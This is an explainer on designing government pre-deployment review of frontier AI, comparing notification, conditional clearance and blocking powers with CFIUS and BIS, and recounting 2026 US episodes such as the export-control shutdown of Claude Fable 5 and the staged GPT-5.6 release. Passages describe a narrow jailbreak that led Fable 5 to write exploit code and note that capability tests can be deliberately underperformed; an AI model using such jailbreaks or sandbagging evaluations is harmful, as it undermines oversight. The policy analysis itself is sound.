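# Designing pre-deployment review of frontier AI: notification, conditional clearance and the power to block

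## Three powers a reviewer can have, and the two systems that have used them

Pre-deployment review is a government's examination of a frontier AI model before the developer releases it to the public or to customers. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks on their own, but these abilities can also help someone break into a network or make a pathogen more dangerous. Release is hard to reverse. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and the government cannot recall the copies.

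When a developer has finished a model and picked a launch date, the law may entitle the government to be told about the launch, to attach conditions to it, or to forbid it. American legislators are choosing among these powers now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before any advanced model could be released. A power to block and a requirement of approval have very different effects when the regulator is slow, unsure or short of staff.

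### Notification, conditional clearance and blocking

A reviewer's power depends partly on whether the developer may proceed if the reviewer doesn't respond, what the reviewer can demand, and who has the burden of proof.

Notification requires a developer to tell the reviewer about a release. The developer files whatever the rules ask for, perhaps a description of the model and a summary of its own safety tests, and may then launch without waiting for a reply. Neither side has to prove anything about the model's safety. The reviewer can demand the filing and possibly answers to follow-up questions, but cannot require changes to the release. A reviewer alarmed by the filing must find another law to act under or try persuasion.

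Conditional clearance lets a developer go ahead if it accepts stated, enforceable conditions. The developer has to wait for an answer, and if none comes by the deadline, the law's default rule determines the outcome. The reviewer can demand changes to the release, such as a smaller first group of customers or stronger safeguards on questions about biology. The burden of proof tends to shift between the two. The reviewer has to identify a risk that justifies the condition, and a developer who objects has to show that a less burdensome measure would address the same risk.

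A block is a decision that forbids a release or orders it undone, and the power to make one is a veto. This power can take two legal forms. Under a plain veto, the developer may release the model unless the reviewer forbids it, and the government has to justify stopping the launch. Under a licensing rule, the release is unlawful until the reviewer approves it, so the developer has to satisfy the reviewer first. An office too overwhelmed to make decisions would therefore let nearly every release through under a plain veto and almost none under licensing.

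These powers are points on a scale, with workable options between them. The most important is notify-and-wait, which lies between notification and clearance. The developer files, delays the launch for a fixed period, and may then proceed without anyone's approval. The reviewer cannot formally refuse, but the pause gives officials time to test the model, raise a problem with the developer, or alert an agency that does have power to act. Small changes in drafting can give the reviewer much more power. If the reviewer can restart the waiting period by asking for more information, notify-and-wait starts to resemble clearance, and if there is no limit on restarts, it is effectively a veto. A power to set conditions is also effectively a veto when no developer could meet those conditions.

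Most real systems combine several of these powers. The United States has two long-running ones that do, and they start from opposite presumptions.

### How CFIUS screens foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is the interagency body that screens foreign investments for national security risk. President Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975. Its present powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress added in 1988 and has amended several times since.

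The Treasury chairs the Committee. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the other regular members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and the White House offices for trade negotiation and for science policy. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals involving farmland or the food industry. The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat in each case but has no vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), the Director also has no policy role, so assessing the threat is kept separate from deciding how to respond.

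The parties to a deal file for review themselves, and for most deals filing is voluntary. Cooley's *CFIUS Overview*, a law firm's guide for clients, describes the narrower set of deals that must be filed before closing. Broadly, these are investments that give a foreigner control of, inside information about, or a say in a business dealing in critical technology, and some investments by companies in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. A party that skips a compulsory filing risks a fine as large as the value of the deal.

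Parties can file either a short form, called a declaration, or a long one. CFIUS charges no fee for a declaration and assesses it quickly. It may then clear the deal, ask for the long form, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from what they have sent. In that last case, the parties may close the deal, but the government can still review it later.

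A notice is the long form, which requires a fee and starts a review. If the Committee needs more time, or if a risk remains unresolved, the review becomes an investigation. Deals involving foreign government control or critical infrastructure also go to an investigation unless senior officials determine that the deal will not harm national security. Before it imposes conditions or sends a case to the President, the Committee must produce an analysis of the threat the buyer poses, the vulnerabilities of the American business, and the consequences if the buyer exploited them.

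The Committee may then clear the deal, either unconditionally or with a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the parties accept security measures in return for clearance. Cooley's examples of these measures include limits on access to personal data, an outside monitor, and a board of American proxies. If no measures would be adequate, the Committee may refer the case to the President, though parties who expect this can withdraw and abandon the deal first. Only the President can prohibit a transaction or order the buyer to sell what it has bought, and the President must announce the decision publicly.

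The statute allows the Committee to suspend a pending deal while reviewing it, although Cooley writes that the Committee can neither suspend nor block a transaction. Only the President can block a deal permanently. Much of the Committee's power comes from its ability to refer a case to the President, which Cooley says gives it considerable leverage to negotiate terms that are voluntary only in name.

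The government bears the burden of proof, but the burden is light. The President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", and that other laws would not be enough to deal with the threat. Courts may not review those findings.

Two provisions together give parties a reason to file a notice voluntarily. CFIUS has a call-in power, which lets it review a deal that nobody filed, with no time limit. A deal that CFIUS has cleared gets a safe harbour, an assurance that the government will not reopen it except for reasons set out in the statute. The government can reopen a cleared deal only if a party gave false or misleading information or left out something material, or if a party seriously breached its mitigation agreement and no other remedy would be adequate.

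The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes a case in which the parties went without that protection. In 2020 a Hong Kong subsidiary of the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment used in military systems, and did not report the purchase. CFIUS asked for a notice in 2024. In July 2025, more than five years after the deal had closed, President Trump prohibited it and ordered Suirui to sell. If CFIUS had cleared the deal in 2020, the government could have reopened the case only over a false statement or a serious breach. CFIUS might also have refused to clear it. Many companies file without being required to because a written clearance protects them far more than the Committee's silence does.

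### How BIS licenses dual-use exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives computer chips as its example.

*Part 736* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, which sets out the general prohibitions in the US export rules, lets a company export without a licence unless the regulations require one. To find out whether they do, the exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item a classification number and one or more reasons for control, such as nuclear proliferation or regional stability. It then checks those reasons against a chart of countries. If the chart shows a licence requirement for that reason and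 destination, the export needs a licence unless a written exception applies. An item the list does not single out can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. An exporter who cannot work out the classification may ask BIS.

The application describes the item, the parties and the intended use. BIS examines the documents, assesses each party's reliability, and reviews any intelligence the government holds. It may then approve the application, return it because no licence is needed, announce an intent to deny it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and one that recommends denial must give reasons and cite their legal basis.

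Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, a case on which the departments disagree goes first to the Operating Committee, whose chair hears the departments and then decides. A department that disagrees with the decision may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes by majority, then to the Export Administration Review Board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes, and finally to the President. A presidential appointee must sign the appeal from the Operating Committee, and the head of the department must personally sign any further appeal, which presumably discourages appeals over small cases. If nobody appeals in time, the last decision stands.

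The applicant learns the outcome but not the details of the concerns each department raised, according to a former chair of the Operating Committee in an article from the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

The effect of a missed deadline depends on who misses it. A department that fails to send BIS a reasoned recommendation on time is treated as having no objection. But if BIS itself runs late, the exporter still has no licence and the prohibition still applies. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that a number of firms described being in this position. Before denying a licence, BIS must send the applicant a letter explaining its intention to deny and any changes that might lead it to reconsider. The applicant may reply, but the denial becomes final without further notice unless BIS tells the applicant that it has changed its mind.

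Even a granted licence protects the exporter less than a CFIUS clearance does, and gives no safe harbour. It can carry conditions, a false statement in the application voids it from the day of issue, and BIS may revoke it in whole or in part without notice.

### Lawful until stopped, unlawful until licensed

Most foreign investments may proceed unless the government stops them, while a controlled export may not leave until the government licenses it. As a result, delay in the investment system mostly leaves the parties uncertain, and the government has to assemble a case and take it to the President to get a prohibition. In the export system, the exporter loses the sale when a license is delayed, and BIS can refuse licenses routinely. The President hears an export case only if the departments cannot settle it among themselves.

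Neither system is purely voluntary or purely mandatory, though. CFIUS requires some filings, and BIS lets much of trade proceed without a license. BIS can apply a strict rule to controlled items partly because the control list limits the rule to those items. A licensing system for AI would similarly need to define which models it covers. With a narrow definition, even a licensing system might affect very few developers.

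### Who tests the models

Under any of these powers, the government has to find out what a model can do. In a typical test, the developer gives evaluators access before launch, sometimes to a version with weaker safeguards. The evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and try to get it to help with requests it is supposed to refuse. They may also measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it.

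In the United States this work falls mainly to a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Older documents use the centre's earlier names.

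The centre's job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made agreements too. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the UK AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the two bodies have tested models together, including at least one before its release.

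Under its founding terms, CAISSI relies on agreements to share models for testing, so it lacks even the weakest of the three powers, which is to require notification. Its tests now feed into a wider federal framework, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes as voluntary and unpublished. Yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

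## How the United States reviewed frontier models in 2026

Congress has given no agency a general power to review frontier models before release. During 2026 federal officials nonetheless tested many of them, held back one launch and shut down two models already in use. They relied on voluntary agreements, an executive order, an export-control letter and several requests with no legal force. Each episode influenced how developers responded to the next.

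### Testing by agreement

On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre has also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

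None of the three powers applied to this testing. NIST describes the product improvements that result from it as voluntary. The centre could warn a developer about a dangerous ability, but the developer decided how to respond.

By then the White House wanted more, and officials were working on a response to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that some officials favoured a system that would let the government see new models first but not block their release. The White House cyber office was separately drafting a rule requiring the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

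A draft order that circulated in May reportedly gave the government 90 days of early access, while developers wanted 14. The difference is large for a company that releases models quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and had Mythos 5.1 by late September, so a 90-day wait would have taken up most of the time between the two releases.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It sets up a classified benchmark of how good a model is at cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

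The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two could choose together. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Agencies had 60 days to finish the framework, until 1 August according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

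The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as ending at public release. If the partners then have it for a month, the government could see it two months before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still meet the terms. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

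Of the three powers, this is a voluntary form of notify-and-wait. The order contains no default rule and no consequence if the agencies find something alarming on the 29th day. Officials' role in choosing partners comes closest to conditional clearance, because it lets them influence who gets a model first, but only if the developer agrees.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the point. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports ten days later.

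### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company spent the weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to help with a wide range of tasks it should refuse.

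According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of the findings.

Accounts differ on what happened next. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the government's calls to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company brushed off officials' concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything. Both sources are anonymous, and neither side has published a record of the calls.

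At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that these included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

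Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. The rule applied only to foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide, including Americans. It could do this only because it runs the models on computers it controls.

Lutnick's letter cited national security laws but did not explain the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said CAISI was responsible for assessing models. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call, but would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

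Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others who have the Amazon report can check the claim. The government has not published an assessment to compare with Anthropic's.

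The letter formally imposed a licensing rule on a single company, which in practice blocked a product that had been public for three days. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis, which it said the letter lacked.

### What an "is informed" letter is

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports, even if the published export rules had not required one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They usually concern named customers and often come before a broader public restriction.

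The directive of 12 June was one of these letters. Anthropic's first statement called it only an export control directive, but Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it has the structure of an "is informed" requirement. Two days after Bloomberg published the text, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described the action the same way. Kessler's testimony makes this nearly certain, because he defended the directive by explaining how BIS issues such letters.

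Kessler said that the letter to Anthropic did not go through interagency review and did not need to, because the State, Defense and Energy Departments do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement on its own, although other departments have a say when a company applies for the licence.

The letter's breadth was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that one of the two provisions Lutnick relied on concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreign person anywhere. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had long advised that remote access to cloud software was not one. The letter's legality is disputed, and a customer sued on 23 June.

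### Reopening in two steps

Commerce relaxed the restriction on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), citing a second letter from Lutnick, reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under the restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to revisit the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

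This was conditional clearance. Anthropic could supply the people on the list, and in return it had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. But it got no safe harbour, because the Secretary could withdraw the permission without first finding that Anthropic had lied or broken a term.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining export controls. He told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more.

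Meanwhile, Anthropic had built a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for harmful requests and stops the main model from answering them. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement inconvenienced users. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same things, the change may have made little difference to attackers.

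Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler suggested that CAISI was responsible for assessing such risks. If Anthropic's account and Kessler's suggestion are both right, Commerce shut down a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly. The testers may have reached that view only after the shutdown, or officials may have been worried about something the tests did not measure.

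Anthropic also committed to giving designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to work with government evaluators and provide computing power for their research. Anthropic published no contract, deadline or penalty for these commitments, which are much looser than a CFIUS mitigation agreement.

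### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch its next models while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were.

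OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request bad news and said the company had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. The company went along because it considered this the surest route to a broad release within weeks.

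OpenAI tested Sol and rated it below the company's highest category of cyber risk. In those tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The limited preview also applied to Terra and Luna, although OpenAI described Sol as its most capable model for cybersecurity. The government has not explained why the request covered all three.

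It is also unclear how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article, says the government had approved them. That part of the arrangement was notification if OpenAI just told officials who was on the list, whereas officials were setting conditions if they could remove names from it.

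The Center for American Progress says Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. No published order had required OpenAI to wait, so in law the episode falls outside all three powers. In practice it worked like conditional clearance, because OpenAI held back the full release, accepted a limit on its first customers and went ahead when officials agreed.

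### The unpublished August framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from press reports.

Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) describes tests of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or support sophisticated cyberattacks. Federal agencies would have access to the model for up to 30 days. The government has not revealed how it will score the tests or what developers must report. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from leading technology companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon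 and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it would not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. These models were less capable than the leading American ones at the time, but nobody can recall them after release.

If these reports are right, the framework is another voluntary form of notify-and-wait. But it is unpublished, so a developer that was not at the meeting may not know whether its next model is covered or which tests to prepare for. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the document, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,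 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The dispute over British testing

The last of those unknowns had already become an issue in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before release. Officials wanted an American review first "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that officials wanted to make sure the systems were secure before developers shared them with partners.

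The request had consequences even though it was not an order. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper summary of the dispute, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. Only months earlier, the institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If the White House had insisted on going first without setting itself a deadline, the British testers could have lost their chance to examine a model before release.

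The administration reversed itself within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The original request was an informal limit on who else could examine a model, and the companies appear to have treated it as something they should obey. It did not require notification or clearance of any release, or block one.

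### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to de facto licensing. In his view, the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Other developers saw from the Anthropic letter what could happen if they did not cooperate, and OpenAI agreed to a staged release two weeks later. Conner grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to one president holding this power in secret and without authority from Congress.

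*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, acknowledged that the order was explicitly voluntary but warned that its review windows and its tier of trusted partners could come to feel mandatory to developers.

The government says that the framework is voluntary and that its action against Anthropic was a separate response to a specific risk. The text of the order supports this. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a federal licence and did not need one until the letter arrived. OpenAI acted on a request.

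Kessler's testimony makes it harder to separate the two. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The head of the licensing agency was naming export controls as the consequence of staying out of a voluntary programme. His answer is better evidence for Conner's view than OpenAI's decision to wait, which could also have reflected goodwill or caution about the model.

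Even so, the arrangement is closer to a veto than to licensing. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 before the government replied, which a licensing rule would have forbidden, but it would have risked receiving a letter like Anthropic's. The government can use this veto with almost no warning, so developers ask first. Officials can still delay a release by answering slowly, but only while the developer is afraid to go ahead without them.

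Companies also make many voluntary CFIUS filings because they fear later action, but a CFIUS clearance gives them protection that developers who cooperated in 2026 did not have. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before launching the model, but Commerce still stopped it three days after the launch.

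## Deciding which models are covered and keeping that scope from growing

A developer must know whether the rules apply to its model before it can decide whether to file. Lawmakers can list controlled items, as the export rules do, or write a legal category and let officials apply it case by case, as CFIUS does. They can also measure the computing power used in training, test what a model can do, or regulate every company that spends enough on frontier AI. Each method has gaps, and some are easy to evade.

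### Lists and legal categories

The Commerce Control List describes items in technical terms, often with numerical limits, so exporters can usually tell whether a product is covered without asking. But a list omits whatever its drafters did not foresee, and manufacturers can design products to stay outside its limits. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, which put them under the limit. BIS rewrote the limit a year later.

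BIS has tried listing AI models too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that it also banned exports of closed model weights to US adversaries. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply and promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

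Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic listed two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not mention successors or equivalents. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's AI policy, cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and faced no controls.

CFIUS reviews "covered transactions". Whether a deal is covered can depend on the foreign buyer gaining control of the American business, which the Committee judges from the facts of each case. This allows it to catch unusual deals that nobody would have thought to list in advance. Before 2018, investors could avoid review by taking a stake too small to give them control. In 2018 Congress extended coverage to some of those stakes and added a clause on transactions designed to evade review.

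An investor can also just not file. The Committee identified thousands of unfiled transactions in 2025, opened 62 official inquiries and requested nine filings, according to *CFIUS at 50*, a review by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

Flexible categories make it hard for companies to tell whether a review covers them. Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control* argues that an elastic concept of security brings more and more transactions under review, often in ways the parties cannot anticipate, and that this uncertainty itself deters investment. An AI review covering "any release that significantly raises the risk of a serious cyberattack" would be hard for developers to evade, but a startup would not know whether to file.

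### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. So did SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a compute threshold is attractive because a developer can measure training compute, knows it before training, and needs expensive hardware to reach the threshold.

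In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, sent to a California working group, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI call compute an excellent initial filter. They argue that it correlates with advanced capability and is difficult to disguise. Small disputes about how to count compute rarely matter, because developers usually fall well above or well below the threshold.

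Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the correlation between training compute and capability is breaking down. In September 2024, shortly before the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding. Such models also improve when users give them more computing power for reasoning, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure. Weil and colleagues reply that, for any fixed amount of reasoning, the model with more training compute tends to do better. That is a good reason to use training compute to sort a large number of models, but not to rely on it to classify a single model near the threshold.

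A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. RAND reports that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later and would no longer be covered. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, many ordinary models exceed the threshold. In response, SB 1047 added a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

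Companies can also dispute how training compute is counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat a failed run, or try a technique that did not help. A model that keeps learning after release may never have a final total. A developer near the threshold could choose whichever counting method keeps its total below it, and regulators would then have to audit its training.

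Exceeding the EU's numerical threshold only creates a presumption that a model is covered. Caputo explains that the legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which an evaluation or a European Commission decision can establish. He expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs some cutoff for deciding which models to examine.

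### Measured capability

Capability tests measure more directly what worries the reviewer. They can catch a small model that is very good at hacking and leave out a large one that isn't. But officials can test only a model that exists, so a developer may not know whether its model is covered until late in training. The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Someone who wants a low score can give the model poor instructions, few tools or little time.

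A capability trigger can discourage safety research. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Government testers would not share that incentive, but they still need the developer to hand over the model.

Tests become less useful as models improve. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Once several models get full marks, a reviewer cannot use the test to tell them apart, and raising the threshold requires a harder test. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that companies were already redesigning theirs. Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others were working on a benchmark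 that would measure how much damage a jailbreak could do as well as whether it was possible.

The reviewer must also choose between a fixed threshold and a moving one. The Center for American Progress calls "frontier" a moving relative benchmark. A moving threshold keeps the number of cases small, but a model can fall out of coverage without becoming any less dangerous. A fixed threshold avoids this but eventually covers nearly every new model. The moving threshold makes more sense once an ability is so widely available that blocking one more release would change little.

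### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so officials could keep track of them.

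This approach covers risks that rules about models cannot, such as a developer failing to protect an important training method from foreign spies or hiring someone who sabotages its security systems. It would also be hard to evade. A company could split its spending among affiliates, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law already have ways to treat such affiliates as one firm, and that a trick by one of a handful of well-known companies would be obvious.

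The spending test misses dangerous models from small companies, which the two authors concede would be a serious gap if powerful capabilities spread widely. A company might also stay far below the $1 billion threshold by building on another developer's published weights. The test also doesn't identify which of a large developer's releases need review. OpenAI would cross the threshold whether it was launching its best model or a cheap one for sorting email.

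Weil and colleagues preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. The two kinds can also be used together, as in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For pre-deployment review, a spending rule could determine which companies must report, and capability tests could then determine which models officials examine.

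### Fine-tuned versions, updates and internal models

Developers often change a model after its original training, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples) or by connecting it to new tools. A rule that treated every change as a new model would produce more filings than the reviewer could handle, but a rule that ignored changes would let a developer get a harmless version cleared and later release a dangerous one.

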